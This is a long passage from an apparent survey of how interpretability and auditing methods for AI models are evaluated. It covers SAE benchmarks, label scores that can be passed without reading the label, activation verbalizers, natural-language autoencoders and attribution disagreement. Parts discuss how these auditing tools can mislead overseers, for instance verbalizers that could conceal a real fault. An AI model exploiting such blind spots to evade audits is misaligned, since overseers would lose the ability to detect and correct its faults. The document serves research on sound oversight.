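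ROAR's toy example for justifying retraining has the same problem. It has 16 features that share a source of noise, and only four of them carry any signal about the answer. The test used the worst possible ranking, which deletes the 12 signal-free features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. But a least-squares model fitted to all 16 features does use those 12, because it can subtract them to cancel the shared noise. The deletion score without retraining therefore reflected what the model used, which is usually what an auditor wants to know, while ROAR reflected where the data held information about the answer.

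*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR also favours blurry maps. This is probably because a retrained network can estimate scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested whether deletion scores without retraining were consistent. They used checks from psychological testing, where a test must be reliable to be valid. They checked whether a score ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next, whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together across images, and whether two scores agree about the same method. They tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on a small network that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes. The scores could be unreliable on individual images and were sensitive to implementation details.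 Different scores also measured different things, although all were supposed to measure faithfulness. Anyone who still uses a deletion score should therefore try several replacement colours and report the scores of a random ranking and an edge detector for comparison.

### Label scores that don't need the label

The most common score for SAEs evaluates the labels. Heap and colleagues used the marked-token test, called fuzzing. Its result is often a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scorer's accuracy on texts that activate the latent and its accuracy on texts that don't.

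In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents and their labels. The runs covered 500 random latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. The AI scorers averaged 0.838. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked, without using the label or the text, averaged 0.979.

The rule works because of how the software prepares its examples. For a latent that responds to days of the week, it might find a text in which "Tuesday" activates the latent most strongly, then keep the eight tokens on either side, making "Tuesday" the ninth of 17. The software marks "Tuesday" and any other token that reaches 30% of its activation. Over 90% of the activating examples had their peak in the middle. An example that doesn't activate the latent has no such peak, so the software uses a random-number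 generator to choose which tokens to mark. It resets the generator for each example, so the marks fall in the same places every time, and almost never in the middle.

The number of marks also distinguishes activating examples from the others. Activating examples averaged 1.9 marks and the others averaged 3.6, and a rule that only counts marks scored 0.969.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks behind these figures from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. A wrong inference would misplace the marks in the non-activating examples. If those marks were in random positions, with 3.6 marks among 17 tokens, the middle token would be marked about 21% of the time. The middle-token rule would then score 0.880, which is no longer clearly better than the AI scorers (p = 0.16). The counting rule doesn't depend on where the marks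 fall, so its result is safer.

The AI scorers also didn't necessarily use either cue. The best evidence is from the only 16 examples per scorer where the middle-token cue points to the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the text activated the latent but the middle token had no mark, and the three scorers correctly said yes to 9, 9 and 10. In the other five, the middle token had a mark but the text didn't activate the latent, and all three scorers correctly said no every time. They seem to have read the text. It is less clear whether they used the counting cue, because they did somewhat better on latents where counting also works better.

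Models trained as scorers are more likely to pick up such cues. Chen trained a small model on the stored examples to predict which tokens activate a latent. Its predictions correlated at 0.526 with the true activations of new latents. The same model trained without labels reached 0.438, or 83% of the original correlation.

Other datasets have different cues. OpenAI published a test in which GPT-4 reads an explanation of a neuron and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. The dataset lists each neuron's five most activating texts first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and none in the others, without using the explanation, gives a correlation of 0.227 with the actual activations. GPT-4's predictions give 0.160, but GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts.

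Fixing the middle-token cue is easy. When Chen cut the texts at random points, the correlation between being in the middle and activating the latent fell from 0.732 to 0.003. To remove the cues from the marks, an evaluator can draw the marks for non-activating examples from the same distribution as the others. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks in the two groups, no rule that reads only the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

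$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that never overlap. With matching distributions, every such rule scores 0.5 on average. Chen derived this second repair without building it.

The more general fix is to report every label score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label and the score for shuffled labels. On the randomly cut texts, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels contain information. Its correlation was higher on the original texts, at 0.478, but the latents ranked in a similar order on both sets. Published rankings of latents may therefore be roughly right even where the scores are too high, though this test covered only 49 latents and one scorer.

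### SAEBench

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited its main quality metrics, after having helped to build the benchmark:

- Sparse probing classifies texts using only the $k$ latents that are most informative about a property. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5.
- Label scoring has a language model predict, from the labels of 1,000 random latents, which new texts activate them.
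- RAVEL tests causal editing, as in the earlier example of Paris and Tokyo.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a biased probe, for instance a profession probe fitted to texts where every doctor is a man. The evaluator deletes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts from one probe for each of four professions. The evaluator deletes the $N$ latents that most damage one probe and subtracts the average damage to the other three.

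The first check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Any spread in the results is noise in the metric, and it sets the smallest difference between two SAEs that one should take seriously. If a single run has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two runs has variance $2\sigma^2$. Five runs give only an estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, so the usual 95% multiplier of 1.96 becomes 2.776, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The smallest reliable difference is

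$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Label scoring | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For label scoring, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.004 = 0.016, so a gap between 0.84 and 0.86 is probably not just noise. For TPP, the threshold is 0.083 and the average score is 0.094, so one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another before a single run of each could separate them.

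Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the multiplier. By the same formula, it falls to about 2.3 with three runs and 1.5 with five. (Chanin gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.) Even with five runs, the required difference in TPP would be about 0.03, a third of the average TPP score.

The audit also tracked four SAEs through training, because a metric can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. With $N=500$, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. With the standard setting of $N=10$, SCR still fell for two of the four.

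A further test used artificial activations, for which the true features are known. SCR at $N=10$ ranked a perfect SAE, built from those features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At $N=500$, SCR correlated at −0.64 with how well an SAE's directions matched the true features. TPP at $N=10$ had essentially no correlation with this match. Sparse probing did much better, with a correlation of 0.70 for single features at $k=1$. Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP.

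In one of the audit's controls, Chanin shuffled the directions of a trained SAE, so that the latent for "Tuesday" might now point in the direction for "France". Sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857 and label scoring stayed at 0.790, but RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing and label scoring depend only on when a latent is active, so an auditor who plans to steer with a latent labelled "deception" can't tell from its label score whether adding its direction will make the model deceptive.

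The benchmark is weakest at comparing SAEs that differ in only one setting, which is the comparison developers usually make. The audit covered four variants of one design, each trained three times. Only 7 of 34 metrics could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation between training runs: four reconstruction scores, sae-probes at two settings, and one part of RAVEL. On several metrics, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. The metrics' rankings were moderately correlated for very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but almost uncorrelated for similar ones (0.08). These comparisons used one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and fairly short training runs.

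The success of sae-probes suggests that developers should use many more datasets and tune the probes more carefully. They should also train each variant several times, because scoring one SAE repeatedly doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

### Questions that the input alone can answer

Methods that use a model to describe activations in words have a different problem, because that model can draw on facts from its own training. Suppose a target model reads "United States", and a second model, the verbalizer, receives the target's activations and has to name the country's currency. If the verbalizer answers "dollar", the activations may have encoded the dollar, or they may have encoded only "United States" and the verbalizer supplied the rest.

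Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods on questions of this kind. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a second model and lets it complete a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of activation oracles, trains the second model to answer questions about activations. The baseline was the same language model given the original text and the question, with no activations at all. These are the average accuracies over six types of fact:

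| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes came last even though it produced one answer to each question for every layer of the second model, and the question counted as correct if any of those answers was right.

Li and colleagues then checked whether a verbalizer could be working from the input text. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from a layer's activations, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. The language model did about as well as LIT on most of the six types of fact. Since both approaches can pass the benchmark, we can't use it to distinguish them, though this doesn't prove that LIT works by reconstructing the input.

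To find out where the answers came from, the team invented people, gave each a home country, a favourite food and so on, and trained the target model on their biographies. When the details fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the team shuffled the details among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. When the details themselves were invented, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six questions, although the target model had learned the answers.

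In the reverse experiment, the team taught the facts to the verbalizer but not to the target, so a faithful description of the target's knowledge would be right only by luck. LIT got between 12% and 45% right, depending on the question, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of this was guessing, because each question had at most ten possible answers. But the result is even more worrying for an auditor, because a verbalizer that reports its own knowledge as the target's could report a nonexistent fault or conceal a real one.

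The fix is to ask about information that only the target has, and to run the text-only baseline every time. Fitting a probe also helps, because it can show whether the activations contain the answer. The Taboo game used to illustrate activation oracles comes closer to this standard because only the target was trained on the secret word, though the target's hints could still reveal it. The experiments by Li and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger verbalizers may behave differently. Larger verbalizers would also contain more knowledge, which makes the text-only baseline harder to beat.

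### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

In a natural-language autoencoder, one model describes an activation and another rebuilds it from the description. The reconstruction score seems harder to game, because a good reconstruction requires the description to contain something specific. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts this, but argues that a description can contain enough to identify an activation and still be false.

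Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description calls him Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but any of them would let the reconstructor infer that the text is giving someone's real name, which may be most of the information it needs.

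Lek and colleagues used a language model to split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the source text. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. A model that saw only the description could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When the team trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two had correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 with the reconstruction score. Some unsupported claims may be true, though, because a description can correctly predict what the model is about to write without any support in the text so far.

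Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested directly whether reconstruction can separate a true description from a false one. The experiment used one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and took one activation from near the end of each of 40 real conversations. It went as follows:

1. Take the NLA's own description of the activation and treat it as true.
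2. Collect rival descriptions.
3. Have the reconstructor turn every description into a vector.
4. Count how often the vector from the true description is closer in direction to the real activation than the vector from a rival.

When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, the true description won all 320 comparisons. Another model then rewrote each true description to change a single claim, in one case replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A judge model discarded rewrites that hadn't changed the meaning, which left 35 conversations. The true description beat the altered one 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error was 6.7 points, and the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%.

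The false rewrites barely increase the error because changing one word moves the reconstructor's output by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at a right angle to its usual error of about 22 degrees. By Pythagoras, the new error is about $\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$ degrees, an increase of 0.06, which matches the average increase Denamganaï measured for the false rewrites. Writing "copyright" during training would therefore hardly have changed the verbalizer's reward. By comparison, a light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the false claim, and using the description of a different conversation added 23.86 degrees.

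Swapping single words without deliberately making a claim false gave results between 48% and 51%, below the 60.2%, so the reconstructor may be slightly sensitive to meaning. The more serious doubt concerns the first step, because Lek and colleagues estimate that 93% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA are contradicted or unsupported. If so, many of the "true" descriptions were already partly false, and some of the rewrites replaced one false claim with another. No score could be expected to distinguish two false claims, so the figure for true claims may be higher than 60.2%. The test also covers only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation, and not claims about what the model intends, which matter more in an audit.

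Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true claim. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. The description rules out half the possibilities but doesn't lower the expected error. Lek and colleagues show that the lowest expected squared error is $2 - 2\|\mu\|$, where $\mu$ is the average of the unit-length activations that fit the description. Left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the error is 2 with or without the description. Lek and colleagues propose a different training reward, based on how well the description helps to remove noise from the activation. This reward reduced the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen and from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B, while the descriptions remained about as useful as before.

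Denamganaï proposes testing descriptions against rivals that are equally specific and differ in one claim. Lek and colleagues use separate judges for usefulness, support in the source and writing, so that a good result on one can't hide a bad result on another. A third check is to intervene on the model. In the couplet about the carrot, the NLA's developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This test is independent of the reconstruction score because the evidence is the model's own output. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that such a test shows only that the state affects the output, not whether words like "belief" or "plan" describe that state correctly.

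### Agents that have read the paper

Some evaluations test whether an AI agent can rediscover a published result about a model's internals. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it work out what individual parts of language models do in six tasks that people had already analysed. GPT-5 compared the agent's answers with the published ones, and the agent seemed to do well.

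One task concerned how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the team asked Claude about this mechanism, it listed the components and their roles from memory. GPT-5 also recalled the paper on this mechanism. This recall wasn't obvious from the agent's work, because the agent never mentioned the paper and got some answers wrong.

The agent was using the experimental evidence to some extent, not just memory. When the team mixed scrambled results with the real ones, its accuracy dropped sharply once the scrambled share passed 70%. The published answers weren't fully reliable. One component was described as attending to the previous token, but in a wider sample that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

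Evaluators could at least detect direct recall by asking the agent's model what it already knows before it runs any experiments. Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published answer. If an agent groups two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) as doing the same job, the evaluator swaps their weights and measures how much the model's predictions change. Groups made by human experts scored better than random groups on all five tasks the team tested. Even when the score shows that two heads are interchangeable, the agent may have described their job incorrectly.

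## What to do when methods disagree

Two interpretability methods can explain the same output differently, and benchmark scores often can't settle which to believe, because different benchmarks rank the methods differently. Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan. Method A lists income, debt and age as the features that mattered most, in that order, while method B lists income, postcode and debt. If the law forbids the lender to use postcodes, an auditor needs to know whether the model used the applicant's postcode.

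### How often attribution methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare raw importance values, because each method has its own units. They instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

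The team turned these habits into six measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top features that are in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | share in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | share in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over features the user picks | 0.4 |
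| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs of those features in the same order | 4/6 |

The two sign scores are based on the assumption that the methods agree on the sign of income but disagree on the sign of debt. The last two rows cover all four features, where postcode ranks fourth for A and age fourth for B.

The experiments covered four of the gradient methods described earlier (the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) and two methods that need only the model's outputs, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME switches features on and off at random and fits a simple linear model to the results. KernelSHAP does the same with weights that approximate Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. The data were criminal-risk scores from the COMPAS system, German loan applications, news articles and photographs.

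On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on feature size. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

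Some of the milder disagreement figures are less reassuring than they look. COMPAS has only seven features, so any two top-five lists must share at least three. Feature agreement therefore can't fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71.

Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that involved it. In a third of cases, they based their choice on a method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested a metric. Intuition is an especially bad guide in an audit, because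 the auditor is looking for behaviour that nobody expects.

### Why they disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods, including these six, all do a version of the same thing. Each fits a simple function $g$, here a linear one, to the model $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\;\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi),$$

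where $\xi$ is a random change to the input and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ after the change. The methods differ in $\ell$ and in the changes they consider. SmoothGrad adds random noise to every feature, and the plain gradient is the limit as that noise shrinks to nothing. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input down towards the baseline. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features off.

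Suppose a credit score is $\min(\text{income}, 10) + 0.5 \times \text{savings}$, and an applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 4.

| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 10 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (20, 0) | 0 | 2 |

All three rows are correct. A small change in income would not change the score, losing all income would lower it by 10 points, and dropping to an income of 20 would not change it. The COMPAS results fit this account. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

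Han and colleagues also proved that no linear explanation of a nonlinear model $f$ can be accurate everywhere. For any such explanation that fits well under one set of changes to the input, there is another set under which its worst error is at least as large as that of the best linear fit to the whole model. The choice of test matters for the same reason. On a network that predicts life expectancy, gradient and SmoothGrad were better at finding unimportant features when the test added noise, while LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients were better when it replaced features with zeros.

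Methods can also differ in how they fill in a missing feature, which could explain the dispute about postcodes. Suppose the model uses income and ignores postcode. If a method fills in income from people with the same postcode, postcode appears to matter because it helps predict income. If the method fills in income from the whole population, it gives postcode no importance. *GRANITE* (2026), which describes a way to find groups of inputs on which explanations agree, traces some disagreements to this choice. Method B may therefore have found a correlation between postcode and income in the data, not a violation by the model.

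*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a procedure for when two methods disagree. The auditor first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares their baselines and how they treat missing features. Next, the auditor reruns each method with more compute to see how much of the gap is approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these steps counts as a real disagreement.

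### A limit on what attributions can show

Even when everyone agrees on the question, a method may be unable to answer it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline inputs $\mu$:

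$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP, have both properties.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. The theorem makes two assumptions:

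- The baseline includes inputs outside the range of changes that the auditor is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Any rule for deciding from the attribution alone then satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

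where the two terms are the worst-case chances of deciding correctly when the output falls and when it rises. Tossing a coin also gives a sum of 1.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the input is $x = 1$, the baseline is 0, and two models both have $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. The first model is a straight line. The second rises to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in both models, but increasing the feature slightly from $x = 1$ raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

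The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might work better on networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

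The result doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear. It doesn't cover the plain gradient either, which reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes. Nor does it stop an auditor from changing the feature and running the model again. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, then $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

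$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials are enough for 92%. The number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for a watermark of ten pixels. Direct testing therefore works well for checking a specific suspicion but badly as a general search.

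*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that an explanation of a single prediction reveals nothing about a model without a guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. One workaround is to average over many models trained on the same data. This may help a scientist studying the data, but an auditor has to explain one particular model, which may rely on postcode even if most of the others don't.

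### Different latents from the same data

For language models, the same problem arises within a single method. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

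SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. An older design, which uses a penalty to keep latents inactive, was more consistent than TopK.

A latent with no partner in the other SAE can still be meaningful. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The closest match in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. An auditor who finds no latent for deception in one SAE might therefore find one after training another SAE with a new seed.

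Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the unstable latents did little damage to reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. More training made latents more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

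The unstable latents seem to be different descriptions of the same thing. Many pairs of directions can describe the same plane, and each run may find a different pair. A test of this idea used artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

This is only partly reassuring for an audit. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and the damage scores are averages over ordinary text, so they can miss a latent for a rare behaviour. Many of the unstable latents responded to trivial things, though, such as word fragments.

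Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which label scores often failed to do in the experiments by Heap and colleagues. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. They also pooled latents from several runs and built a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most. This SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well.

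Good benchmark results don't show that an SAE has found reproducible latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was nearly as good with 5 million tokens, but for one common design only 2% of the latents matched the reference, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. The paper recommends checking reproducibility whenever someone uses an individual latent as evidence.

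### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour on its own. Researchers often present a circuit as the mechanism behind the behaviour, which assumes there is only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

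Researchers ran every possible circuit in a network trained on XOR as a separate network, and 85 of them made no errors. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates. For example, XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

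In a stricter approach, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps. Changing those neurons must alter the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. A test of just two candidate algorithms produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, so large models that use their neurons more efficiently may be less ambiguous. Nobody can run this search on a whole language model, but in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

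Two circuits may also differ because each correctly describes the model on different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task. It proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them and then finding a circuit for each group.

### Choosing a method

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that explanations aren't unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. An auditor can accept this for some purposes, such as predicting the effect of disabling a certain component. But as in the earlier example of units A and B, finding one working circuit doesn't rule out another route to the same answer.

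Disagreement can also be legitimate, as the credit-score example showed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that competing criteria for faithfulness itself define different quantities, and that only an explanation's purpose can determine which criterion it should satisfy. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts that methods measure different things and concludes that testing only one is not enough to call a model's explanations stable.

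Running several methods is a reasonable way to collect leads, but voting among them is not a good way to decide. Chaszczewicz reports an argument by Neely and colleagues (2021) that using agreement as a test assumes one of the methods is already nearly ideal. Han's team used seven methods to explain a linear regression, whose weights are known. Five of them gave similar answers, but they returned each weight multiplied by the input value, which is a sensible answer to a different question. Only the gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, and a vote would have rejected them five to two. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them, but agreement produced by training is even weaker evidence that the explanations are correct.

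The auditor should therefore write down the question before choosing a method. For the refused loan, the question might be "Would this applicant have got the loan with a different postcode and everything else unchanged?" The auditor can answer that by changing the postcode and running the model again, without deciding between A and B. Attribution becomes useful when there are too many features to try, because it can produce a shortlist to test directly.

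To decide which method should produce the shortlist, the auditor needs a case with a known answer. The auditor could train two models on similar loan data, one that relies on postcode and one with every postcode weight fixed at zero. A suitable method lists postcode for the first model but not the second. If B lists it for both, its result for the real lender is not evidence of a violation. The test cases should resemble the real model and data as closely as possible because, as Chaszczewicz warns, success on data with known answers doesn't necessarily carry over to real data.

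## Planting bugs in image classifiers and asking people to find them

Between 2020 and 2024, several teams trained image classifiers with deliberate faults, produced explanations of the classifiers' predictions, and checked whether the explanations revealed the faults. Some checks used a formula to compare a saliency map with the location of the faulty feature. In others, people looked at the explanations and judged what, if anything, was wrong with the model. The two kinds of check gave different results.

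### Four bugs, and a map that people misread

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of bug:

- Spurious background: in the training photographs, every bird appears against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest.
- Wrong labels: 10% of the training images have the wrong label.
- Re-initialised layers: part of a trained network goes back to random weights, as might happen through a coding error.
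- Unfamiliar inputs: the network receives images unlike its training data, such as pictures of clothing given to a digit classifier.

The network with the spurious background got 97% right on pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal in them, so it had learned to use the background. The team could therefore draw the correct saliency map, with all the importance on the background and none on the animal. They used SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure from the earlier randomisation tests, to compare it with the maps from 15 methods. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and random noise scored almost zero.

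The other two scored below 0.08. One of them, VarGrad, measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image. The team also used a more lenient mask, which weights the background by the map of that background with no animal present. On this mask every method scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad moved from second-last to first with 0.98. A method's rank can apparently depend on how the evaluator defines the correct answer.

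The maps helped less with the other bugs. For wrong labels, the team compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a viewer would have little chance of spotting the mistake. A method that ranks training images by their influence on the model did better. A search in that order reached a mislabelled image after 11% of the training set on average, while a random order would take about half. When upper layers were re-initialised, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and related methods barely changed, as in the 2018 tests. For unfamiliar inputs, a clothing classifier and a digit classifier produced gradient maps of the same piece of clothing that looked alike, with a similarity of 0.70, although the rankings of their pixels were uncorrelated.

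Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Most had some experience of machine learning. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether the model was ready to sell. One of the models had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, with beagles in a canyon and pugs on a highway. These are the average ratings:

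| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model with spurious backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people rated the faulty model at least 1.5 points lower than the normal one, though some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, which had the best score of all 15 methods on the strict mask, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. The comparison is loose because the mask scores came from the network for birds and dogs and the ratings from the one for dog breeds. Still, an auditor who chose a method by its mask score would have chosen one that did not lower people's ratings of the faulty model.

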